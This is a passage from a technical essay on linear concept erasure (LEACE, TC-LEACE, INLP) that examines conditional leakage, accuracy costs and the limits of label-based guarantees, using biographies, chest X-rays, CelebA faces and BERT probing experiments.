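The second audit compares an attack on the erased vectors with a ceiling, the score attainable from the task label alone. A score above the ceiling proves conditional leakage, but a score below it doesn't rule leakage out. The attack on all patients scored 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886, so it doesn't show whether the vectors reveal anything beyond the diagnosis. Based on the published counts, only about a fifth of the pairs of one patient with a tube and one without share a diagnosis. An attacker can rank those pairs well and still score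 below the ceiling if erasure has made the other four fifths harder to rank.

The same effect appears in the two-axis example. Ranking everyone by the erased score gives an AUROC of 0.56 for gender, far below the ceiling of 0.8, but the same score ranks a woman and a man in the same job correctly 93% of the time.

Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) relied on such a comparison in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*. Their system sends compressed face images so that a receiver can detect smiles, while hiding whether the person is male. An attacker identified sex with 54.8% accuracy, compared with 58.0% for guessing from the smile label. They concluded that the transmitted vectors reveal no more about sex than the task prediction does. These two figures don't establish that, though it may be true, because the attacker did not also receive the smile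 label.

### Which patients the classifier misses

An AUROC for pneumothorax is an average over pairs of patients, one with the condition and one without. In *cross-group pairs*, only one patient has a chest tube. By the published counts, about 39% of the pairs are cross-group, but they account for 73% of the linear classifier's loss. In nearly all of them, one image shows a treated pneumothorax and the other shows neither a pneumothorax nor a tube.

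Before erasure, the linear classifier ranked treated pneumothoraces above such images 95% of the time and untreated ones 89% of the time. Afterwards, the figures were 61% for treated and 81% for untreated. The classifier had become much worse at recognising the treated patients, who fit the correlation like the female nurses in the two-axis example.

Some of this loss may be welcome, because classifiers are known to use chest tubes as a shortcut for pneumothorax, and the shortcut fails for patients who have not been treated yet. Before erasure, the linear classifier's pneumothorax score predicted tube status with an AUROC of 0.909, which is above the ceiling, so the score must have reflected tubes as well as the diagnosis. But removing the shortcut would not by itself make treated cases so much harder to detect than untreated ones, or explain the eight-point loss on pairs in which neither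 patient had a tube.

He and colleagues also tested a method that other researchers had proposed for protecting chest X-ray representations. It regresses the vectors on the protected attribute, then uses each patient's own label to subtract the fitted part. Among patients with the same diagnosis, this raised the neural network's AUROC for tube status from 0.877 to 0.944, and the increases were similar or larger with two other encoders. The fitted difference between patients with and without tubes is partly the difference between diseased and healthy lungs. Subtracting it from only the patients with tubes creates a new difference between them and others with the same diagnosis. If a representation of biographies encoded gender only through occupation, the same procedure would separate female and male nurses, moving the women from 1 to 0.4 and the men from 1 to 1.6.

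### Predicting the cost in advance

The offset that guardedness imposes can be calculated before erasing anything, as shown below for nurses and gender. He and colleagues assume that the task score is normally distributed with the same variance in all four groups, and that erasure does not change how well the score separates the task classes among people with the same value of the erased attribute.

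1. Measure the AUROC for telling nurses from others among women only and among men only, and convert each into a distance in standard deviations, Δ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC).
2. Calculate the offset δ = π₀Δ₀ − π₁Δ₁, where Δ₁ is the distance for women and Δ₀ for men.
3. The predicted AUROC for female nurses against men in the other job is Φ((Δ₁ + δ)/√2). For male nurses against women in the other job, it is Φ((Δ₀ − δ)/√2).
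4. Weight these two figures by how common each kind of pair is, and compare the result with the AUROC before erasure.

If a classifier scores 0.90 within each gender and β is 0.5, the predicted score is 0.74 for pairs that follow the correlation and 0.97 for pairs that go against it. Pairs that follow the correlation are always more common, so the gain on the other pairs does not make up for the loss.

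To test the method, He and colleagues used CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels. They chose 100 pairs of labels in advance, one to keep and one to erase, and 85 pairs had enough photographs in every combination. The association between the two labels ranged from zero to 0.684, the value for smiling and high cheekbones. Averaged over the label pairs, LEACE lowered linear classifiers' scores on cross-group pairs by 0.011 to 0.014, depending on which of four encoders produced the vectors. In the third of label pairs with the strongest associations, the loss was 0.031 to 0.039. The loss predicted in advance was off by about 0.003 on average, and the predictions explained 92% to 96% of the variation between label pairs.

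The predicted cross-group loss for the chest X-rays was 0.146, and the actual loss was 0.128. The prediction was too high because LEACE equalises the group averages only approximately in new patients. This method of prediction does not work for neural networks, which lose much less than it predicts.

Conditional leakage was also high on CelebA, with an AUROC between 0.860 and 0.900 after LEACE. Most of this is the nonlinear leakage described in the previous section and has little to do with correlation, because most of the 85 pairs are only weakly associated. The linear leakage is better evidence for the theorem. With vectors from CLIP, a logistic regression given the task label scored 0.579 on average and 0.619 for the most strongly associated pairs.

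### Erasing within each occupation

When Ravfogel and colleagues introduced INLP, they noted that a whole dataset may be guarded for gender while gender remains recoverable among the nurses alone. They therefore trained each round's probe on a single, randomly chosen occupation or sentiment, though the resulting projection still applies to the whole dataset. With 300 rounds and 28 occupations, each occupation gets about eleven probes on average, but this doesn't guarantee that a new probe would fail to recover gender within every occupation afterward.

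Adversarial removal has a similar variant. In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022) gave the adversary the task label, such as occupation, so that the encoder has to hide the protected attribute even when the label is known. On biographies, with gender and economic status as the protected attributes, they compared the fairest models that lost at most 5% of accuracy. An ordinary adversary reduced the TPR gap from 44.5 to 38.0 points, and the new one reduced it to 36.3 with about the same accuracy. The 1.7-point difference is within the variation between runs. On tweets, the gap was 4.8 points with the new adversary and 7.1 with the ordinary one. Both versions still have the moving-target problem of adversarial training.

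Eid and colleagues fit a separate LEACE projection for each task class and refit all of them every five passes through the data while the encoder trains. At inference, the receiver first predicts the class and then applies the matching projection. The method requires control over the encoder's training, which a hospital using someone else's network does not have.

He and colleagues' own method, *task-conditional LEACE* or TC-LEACE, is a single linear map for vectors that already exist. It calculates the covariance with gender separately within each occupation, c₀ and c₁, and removes both:

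TC-LEACE(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) Q_c Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of all the vectors and Q_c is the orthogonal projection onto the span of Σ^(−1/2)c₀ and Σ^(−1/2)c₁. The formula is the same as for LEACE except for the directions that it removes. It no longer has to remove the part of the gender direction that comes from the difference between occupations. Fitting the map takes both labels for every example, but applying it takes neither.

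In the two-axis example, c₀ and c₁ both lie on the gender axis, so TC-LEACE removes only that axis. Occupation accuracy is then 97.7%, compared with 80.2% after LEACE. Women and men in the same job become indistinguishable, but the remaining coordinate still predicts gender with 79% accuracy because nurses are mostly women.

On the chest X-rays, TC-LEACE reduced the linear classifier's loss in AUROC from 0.176 to 0.042, leaving an AUROC of 0.865. The attacker's AUROC within a diagnosis was 0.767, almost the same as after LEACE. Keeping the chest-tube shortcut does not explain the whole improvement, because the linear classifier also did better on pairs in which neither patient had a tube, scoring 0.854 after TC-LEACE and 0.808 after LEACE.

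Haghighatkhah and colleagues had already tried much the same idea on *Bias in Bios*. Their mean projection removed 28 directions, one for each occupation. TC-LEACE would remove the same directions if extended to 28 classes, so by the equal-kernel theorem, a linear classifier retrained without regularisation should do equally well after either method.

### The price of TC-LEACE

TC-LEACE gives up overall guardedness. The remaining covariance between the vectors and gender is

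Cov(X′, Z) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) Cov(X′, W),

which is what imputation through occupation would produce. An attacker without the diagnosis therefore did better on the X-rays after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, with an AUROC of 0.857 against 0.804. An auditor who looked only at this figure would conclude that TC-LEACE leaks more.

The method also needs enough examples of every combination of labels. Only 170 of the X-rays showed a tube without a pneumothorax, so each run had about 100 from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. For patients without a pneumothorax, logistic regression identified tubes slightly better after TC-LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608). When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the vectors to be released, the figures fell to 0.502 for TC-LEACE and 0.564 for LEACE. A hospital can do this if it has both labels for everything it plans to release, and the protection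 is then much closer to the guarantee. Extending the method to 28 occupations would require enough women and men in each one.

Nonlinear classifiers can still partly recover the erased attribute. Even when the erasers were fitted on the released vectors, a neural network identified tubes within a diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.655 after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.740 after LEACE. He and colleagues do not offer a nonlinear eraser with a conditional target.

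Their hypothesis that TC-LEACE would reduce the linear cross-group loss on CelebA, averaged over all 85 pairs, also failed. The loss fell by 0.0065 to 0.0071, but after correction for multiple tests the p-values were between 0.056 and 0.109, above their limit of 0.05. TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss for the most strongly associated third of the pairs and made almost no difference for the middle third. For the weakest third it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. This pattern agrees with the theory, but the breakdown into thirds was descriptive and not one of the planned tests. The tests on X-rays had succeeded, but the researchers had explored those data before fixing their hypotheses.

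### When each target is the right one

For privacy, the choice depends on what the recipient is allowed to know. A hospital that shares vectors for detecting pneumothorax has accepted that recipients will learn the diagnosis and what it implies about treatment. Suppressing that inference would make the vectors less useful without hiding anything the hospital meant to hide, so the hospital should erase within each diagnosis. If recipients must not be able to infer the attribute by any route, the vectors must be independent of it overall, so that neither linear nor nonlinear readers can recover it. The hospital must then accept a less accurate diagnosis from the vectors, because an accurate one would reveal something about the tubes. It must also keep the true diagnosis from recipients, since combining it with the erased vectors could reveal more.

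In fairness applications, overall independence corresponds to demographic parity, which requires a classifier to select women and men at the same rate. Independence within each occupation corresponds to equalized odds, which requires the same error rates for women and men with the same true label. Han and colleagues repeat a well-known objection to demographic parity. An employer who chooses carefully among applicants from one group and at random among those from another can hire both at the same rate while treating qualified people in the second group unfairly. Erasing within occupations is therefore the better way to reduce the TPR gap, although equal averages there do not guarantee a gap of zero.

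How the data arose also matters if the goal is a classifier whose output would stay the same if only the protected attribute changed. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) prove that the predictions of such a classifier must satisfy conditions that depend on the causal setting. When the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's rating of a film shapes the review, the predictions must be independent of the attribute given the label. When the text causes the label (for example, a product review earns votes for being helpful) and a common cause links the label to the attribute, the predictions must be independent of the attribute overall. The label also shapes the data in biographies, where a person's occupation affects what is written, and in X-rays, where a collapsed lung changes the image, which favours erasing within each class.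 Veitch and colleagues warn that enforcing the wrong condition may discard more information than necessary, and that satisfying the right one does not prove that a classifier would ignore a change in the attribute.

Erasing gender within each occupation also takes the occupation labels as given. If employers kept women out of surgery, the labels reflect that exclusion, and the erasure leaves the association between gender and surgery in place. Someone who objects to that association would need to erase gender overall, which loses accuracy, or condition on a different label.

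When the association is weak, the choice has little effect on accuracy, and LEACE is simpler because it needs only one set of labels and removes only one direction. The advance prediction can help with this decision because it uses the original vectors to estimate how much accuracy a linear classifier would lose under the overall target.

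## A guarantee about labels is not a guarantee about a concept

Overall erasure and erasure within each occupation both start from a column of gender labels. For overall erasure, the guarantee fits in one line. If zᵢ is the label of biography i, z̄ the average label and x′ᵢ the edited vector, then

Σ (zᵢ − z̄) x′ᵢ = 0,

where the sum runs over the biographies used to fit the eraser. It follows that no linear predictor of these labels beats a constant guess on these biographies, under any convex loss.

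The equation would hold exactly even if the labels came from coin flips. LEACE would then remove whatever small difference chance had produced between the two groups. The edit is linked to gender only through how people made the labels and chose the sample.

### How the labels came about

*Bias in Bios* takes its gender labels from pronouns. An eraser fitted to these labels removes the average difference between biographies that use "she" and those that use "he". For most people the pronoun matches gender well enough, but the guarantee doesn't cover anyone the two labels leave out.

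Random mistakes in such a column do little harm. If a labeller mislabels people without regard to anything else in their biographies, the two group averages move closer together, but the difference between them keeps its direction, so LEACE still removes that direction completely. Systematic mistakes are worse because they change the direction. In the two-axis example, 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. If the labeller records half of the male nurses as women, the difference between the recorded groups points along (0.78, 1) instead of (0.6, 1). The eraser equalises the averages of the recorded groups, but the real women now average 0.36 below the real men on the surviving score, w − 0.78z.

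In the GloVe experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues computed the labels from the word vectors instead of collecting them from people. They took the 150,000 most common words, measured how far each word's vector lies along the direction between "he" and "she", and labelled the 7,500 words at each end as masculine or feminine. A word's label therefore depends on its vector, whatever the word means. A linear classifier could separate the two groups perfectly before erasure because a linear score had defined them.

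The labelling rule also determines what an eraser has to remove. If the word vectors are roughly normally distributed, the difference between the mean feminine and mean masculine vectors is proportional to Σg, where g is the he–she direction and Σ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Mean projection and LEACE remove the direction Σg, which is parallel to g only if the he–she coordinate is uncorrelated with every direction orthogonal to g. Otherwise, the removed direction also contains topics that correlate with the he–she coordinate across the vocabulary.

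Even grammatical labels involve choices. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* that "walked" can be singular or plural depending on the sentence, and that the French adjective "marron" can be masculine or feminine. In their experiments, they ignore context and define each concept by lists of words. For opinions about restaurants, they asked ChatGPT to write the lists of positive and negative adjectives, so their results about praise for the food apply to praise expressed in the words ChatGPT chose.

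### The removed direction depends on the sample

Even with perfect labels, the direction depends on who is in the data. The table repeats the two-axis calculation for three samples. In each sample, half of the people are women and the second coordinate records gender as +1 or −1.

| Women who are nurses | Men who are nurses | Correlation | Removed direction | Surviving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
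| 80% | 20% | 0.6 | (0.6, 1) | w − 0.6z |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | (0, 1) | w |
| 20% | 80% | −0.6 | (−0.6, 1) | w + 0.6z |

Although neither gender nor its representation changes between the first sample and the last, the "gender direction" turns by 62 degrees, from pointing partly towards nursing to pointing partly away from it.

An eraser fitted to one of these samples fails on the others. Suppose a company fits LEACE to the first sample and applies it to people like those in the second. The remaining score, w − 0.6z, then averages −0.6 for women and 0.6 for men. With noise of 0.5 on each axis, guessing "man" whenever the score is positive is right 62% of the time in the second sample and 85% of the time in the third.

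No other linear score would fix this. To guard gender in the second sample, a linear score must give no weight to z. A score without z guards gender in the first sample only if it gives no weight to w either. So in this example, an eraser that guards gender at two different correlations has to delete everything.

Ravfogel and colleagues state that INLP needs a large training sample from the same distribution as the data it will be used on. They call this hard to achieve in practice and leave it to the user to check. In medicine, the share of patients with a disease often differs between groups, and He and colleagues infer that erasing race or sex from medical images overall would also suppress these genuine differences. The differences vary between hospitals, so an eraser fitted at one hospital may remove the wrong amount of disease information at another.

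### What would change if only gender changed

A concept, in the ordinary sense, does not change with the sample. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* defines a concept's features by what would change if the concept changed. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) builds a theory of concept directions on a similar idea. It defines a concept as any factor of variation that can be changed in isolation, and calls two concepts *causally separable* if every combination of their values makes sense. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, because a text can't switch to both at once.

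Two outputs that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen", form a *counterfactual pair*. Park and colleagues define the concept's direction as the one along which all such pairs differ. In the two-axis example, the counterpart of a female nurse at (1, 1) is a male nurse at (1, −1). The difference is (0, 2), and it is the same in both jobs and at every correlation. The difference between the group averages is (1.2, 2) at a correlation of 0.6, and it has two parts:

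(1.2, 2) = (0, 2) + (1.2, 0).

The first part is the difference within pairs. The second is the difference that would remain between the women and the men if each woman were replaced by her male counterpart, and it comes entirely from who holds which job. With gender labels alone, we can compute only the sum of the two parts.

Park and colleagues make the same contrast with a probe for language. If French texts were disproportionately about men, the probe could come to rely on gender, whereas a direction built from translation pairs would not include it. Using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, they built directions for 27 concepts from pairs of single words. For all but one concept, the differences within pairs aligned with the concept's direction much better than the differences between random words did. Adding the male-to-female direction to the model's vector for "Long live the" changed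 the most likely next word from "king" to "queen", but did not change the odds of "King" against "king". Pairs can therefore yield a direction that changes one concept without changing another, at least for single words.

Other experiments confirm that probes trained on labels pick up correlated features. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) tested probes for a noun's gender and number on counterfactual versions of real sentences. The probes lost accuracy in every setting, and lost a great deal when given a vector for the whole sentence instead of one for the noun. Adding counterfactual sentences to the training data helped considerably. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that a linear classifier often reaches high accuracy on a concept while relying heavily on features that predict the concept but aren't necessary for it.

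### Ten pairs against ten learned directions

In the GloVe experiments, removing ten hand-picked pair differences left a linear classifier 80.7% accurate on the gender labels, while ten rounds of INLP, which uses the labels, left it at 54.4%. Ravfogel and colleagues took the pairs from earlier work. One pair was the names Mary and John, and the rest were pronouns such as "she" and "he", family words, and general words for women and men.

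They concluded that the vectors encode gender in many subtle ways that are hard for people to imagine. This is plausible because words like "pregnant" and "beard" carry information about gender but don't belong to any obvious pair, so these ten pairs could easily miss it.

But the way they made the labels supports another reading. They labelled each word by its original value on the he–she direction, and since she–he was one of the ten pairs, the removal set that value to exactly zero for every word. The classifier must have reached 80.7% by using other features that correlate with the he–she direction across the vocabulary. Some of these may be gender cues that the pairs missed. Others may be topics such as sport or fashion, and removing those is collateral removal. Ravfogel and colleagues describe INLP as finding directions that correlate with the labelling, which fits both readings.

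The comparison may also have been uneven. The probe in each round of INLP separated three classes of words (masculine, feminine and neutral), so ten rounds may have removed more than ten directions.

Word pairs not used in the removal, such as aunt–uncle and actress–actor, would help decide between the two readings. If the words in each pair still differed consistently after removing the ten hand-picked directions, those directions missed some gender information. If they no longer did, INLP's 26-point advantage came mostly from removing correlated content. The nearest-neighbour results suggest that INLP removed at least some content besides gender, because it changed far more neighbours than mean projection, which hid the labels just as well.

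### Does a model use what an eraser removes?

In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues infer that BERT uses a property if erasing it harms word prediction. The inference needs these premises:

1. After the edit, the model can no longer use the property.
2. The edit leaves intact everything else that the model uses.
3. The edited vectors are close enough to normal ones for the model to work properly on them.

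If erasure instead does no harm, the researcher's inference that the model does not use the property depends mainly on the first premise.

That premise fails when more layers follow the edit. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one layer of BERT and then trained new probes on the layers after it. Compared with an unedited model, these probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points when the edit was in one of the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points when it was later. After the early edits, the nonlinear layers in between had made the property linearly readable again. So if an early erasure doesn't harm word prediction, that may be only because later layers recovered the property.

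Correlation makes the second premise false. In the two-axis example, an occupation classifier that uses only whether w is positive does not use gender, and it is right 97.7% of the time. After LEACE its accuracy falls to 80.2%, so an amnesic probe would lead to the false conclusion that the classifier uses gender.

The original classifier never used gender information, but both of Elazar and colleagues' controls, random directions and restored labels, would wrongly suggest that it did. If the two axes were part of a 768-dimensional representation, removing one random direction would do almost no damage, so the loss would seem specific to gender. When the classifier is retrained with each person's gender restored, it can undo the shift between female and male nurses, and its accuracy recovers to 96.7%, so the missing gender information seems to have caused the loss.

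Mean projection and LEACE did better than INLP on both controls, so Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that these methods can establish the causal link that INLP could not. Their results rule out the number of removed directions as the cause of the damage, but the damage could still come from losing something correlated with the grammatical labels, for the reason the occupation classifier illustrates.

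Their figures also show how much the third premise matters. Mean projection and LEACE both remove the directions in which the averages of the grammatical classes differ, so by the equal-kernel theorem their outputs contain the same information. Yet erasing syntactic dependency lowered BERT's word prediction accuracy by 14.6 points with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE. For fine part of speech, the losses were 28.7 and 23.2 points. BERT's reliance on syntax can't depend on which eraser a researcher chooses, so about half of the 14.6-point loss must come from where mean projection places the edited vectors. The *LEACE* researchers' layer-by-layer test showed that the apparent location of a property in BERT also depends on the eraser.

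The finding that erasing part of speech affects some kinds of words much more than others has held up better. Elazar and colleagues hid words from BERT, erased coarse part of speech and measured how often it could still predict them. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% for determiners such as "the" and from 78.0% to 4.3% for conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% for nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Dobrzeniecka and colleagues saw the same pattern with LEACE in a small sample, where accuracy fell by 68 points for determiners and not at all for verbs.

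A few words, such as "the", account for most occurrences of determiners, so the average vector for determiners must be close to the average for those words. Removing it could make those words harder to predict even if BERT had no general notion of a determiner, though BERT may well use part of speech to decide that a function word belongs in a gap.

Elazar and colleagues advise caution about causal interpretations and describe what they remove as only an approximation of the abstract property. Their better-known result, that a property can be easy to probe without being important for prediction, should also be read cautiously. They found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure, but they compared only six properties.

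### Comparing erasure with real changes

Guerner and colleagues try to measure the concept while setting its correlates aside. They begin with a tiny language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular ("goes"), so anyone who knows which verb is coming also knows the number. An eraser that had to remove all information about number would also have to remove the verb's identity, and in their two-dimensional example nothing would be left.

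To break the correlation, they split each of a language model's vectors into the part that the eraser removes and the part that it keeps, then combine the kept part from one context with removed parts from other contexts chosen at random. In the tiny language, this produces contexts where the next word should be "walks", although that word never occurs in the language. If whether the model predicts a singular or plural form still depends on the kept part after averaging over these combinations, the eraser has left some of the concept in place. The measurement uses the model's own word probabilities, so it needs no probe.

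Guerner and colleagues tested LEACE on verb number in English, grammatical gender in French, and opinions about the food, service, noise and ambience of restaurants. On average, LEACE removed 64% of the information about the concept, and the removed direction alone carried only 50% of it. What remained after erasure held 83% of the other information about the next word, while the removed direction alone carried about 23% as much of this other information as the whole vector. LEACE thus removed only part of each concept, along with a fair amount of other information. Guerner and colleagues can't tell whether the shortfall comes from correlated features or from concepts that the models encode nonlinearly.

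The results for English verb number were better. For the larger of two GPT-2 models, LEACE removed 78% of the concept without measurably damaging other information. When the researchers replaced the removed part with one from a context of the opposite number, the model switched between forms such as "walk" and "walks" almost as reliably as it had originally chosen the correct form. The same replacement failed for French gender.

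These tests still use vectors that no real text produces. CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews, allows a more direct comparison because people rewrote each review to change one aspect, such as the food, and leave the rest alone. Researchers can check whether editing a review's vector changes a classifier's star rating in the same way as rewriting the review. The table gives the mismatch in direction between the two effects when the classifier predicts one to five stars, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated. "Replacement" means that Guerner and colleagues substituted the removed part instead of deleting it.

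| Model | INLP | LEACE | LEACE with replacement | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| RoBERTa | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

Deleting a concept differs from changing its value, so the two should not be expected to have exactly the same effect, and replacement does help with two of the models. But LEACE does worse than INLP on BERT and RoBERTa, despite making the smaller edit and giving the stronger guarantee. On GPT-2, neither eraser changes the ratings in a direction related to the effect of a real change in the review.

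The effects of editing a language model are also hard to isolate. The model chooses words partly at random, so a sentence it writes after the edit may differ by chance. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for generating the sentence the edited model would have written with the same randomness. A model can sample a word by adding random noise to each candidate's score and choosing the highest total. Given a finished sentence, the method infers noise that could have produced it, then runs the edited model with that noise, so any remaining difference comes from the edit. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues found that common interventions have considerable undesired side effects.

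### What a guarantee about gender would take

A guarantee about gender itself requires either data in which someone has changed only gender or assumptions that replace such data.

With suitable pairs, the guarantee could be strong. Let x₁ and x₀ be the vectors for two versions of a biography, one about a woman and one about a man. If a projection P satisfies

P(x₁ − x₀) = 0

for every pair, the two versions of each biography become the same point, and no reader of any kind can tell them apart. This extends to a new biography only if its two versions differ along directions that the training pairs already covered.

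Such an eraser would not achieve linear guardedness. In the two-axis example, it would remove only the gender axis, as TC-LEACE does, so occupation would still predict gender. When gender and occupation are correlated, a user has to choose between a guarantee about the labels and one about the effect of changing a person's gender.

Without pairs, the user can assume that women and men in the same occupation are alike except in gender. The difference between their averages within each occupation is then the same as the difference within pairs, and erasing within each occupation removes it. But real biographies also differ in seniority, country and specialism, which may be correlated with gender even among surgeons. Veitch and colleagues proved that the condition an invariant classifier must satisfy depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label, so the user must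 also assume a causal direction.

It is also unclear what "only gender" means. The pair of nurses above keeps the job fixed. But if gender influences which job people take, a woman who works as a nurse might have taken the other job had she been a man. Suppose this influence accounts for the whole imbalance between 80% and 20%. If the counterfactual lets the job change too, the average difference within pairs becomes (1.2, 2), the same as the difference between the group averages. On this reading, the direction that LEACE removes is the full effect of gender, including its effect on careers, and losing occupation information is part of erasing gender. Which reading is right depends on what the user wants to remove, which data can't determine.

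Word pairs also have limits. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as a concept that no specific word pair represents, and notes that a single pair can match several concepts. "Mary" and "John", for example, differ in more than gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that some features, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, have no natural opposite. Park and colleagues acknowledge that pairs of whole contexts differing in only one concept are hard to find, so they derive their steering directions from single words.

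They also report that separable concepts have nearly orthogonal directions under a measure of angle estimated from the model's vocabulary, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal anyway. The success of the king-to-queen edit does not depend on the orthogonality result.

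The easiest way to make pairs of biographies is to have a program swap the names and pronouns. An eraser built from these pairs would remove the difference that the swap makes to the vector. It wouldn't necessarily remove the gender information from words such as "husband" and "mother", because they appear in both versions. Such words helped De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifiers identify gender without names and pronouns.
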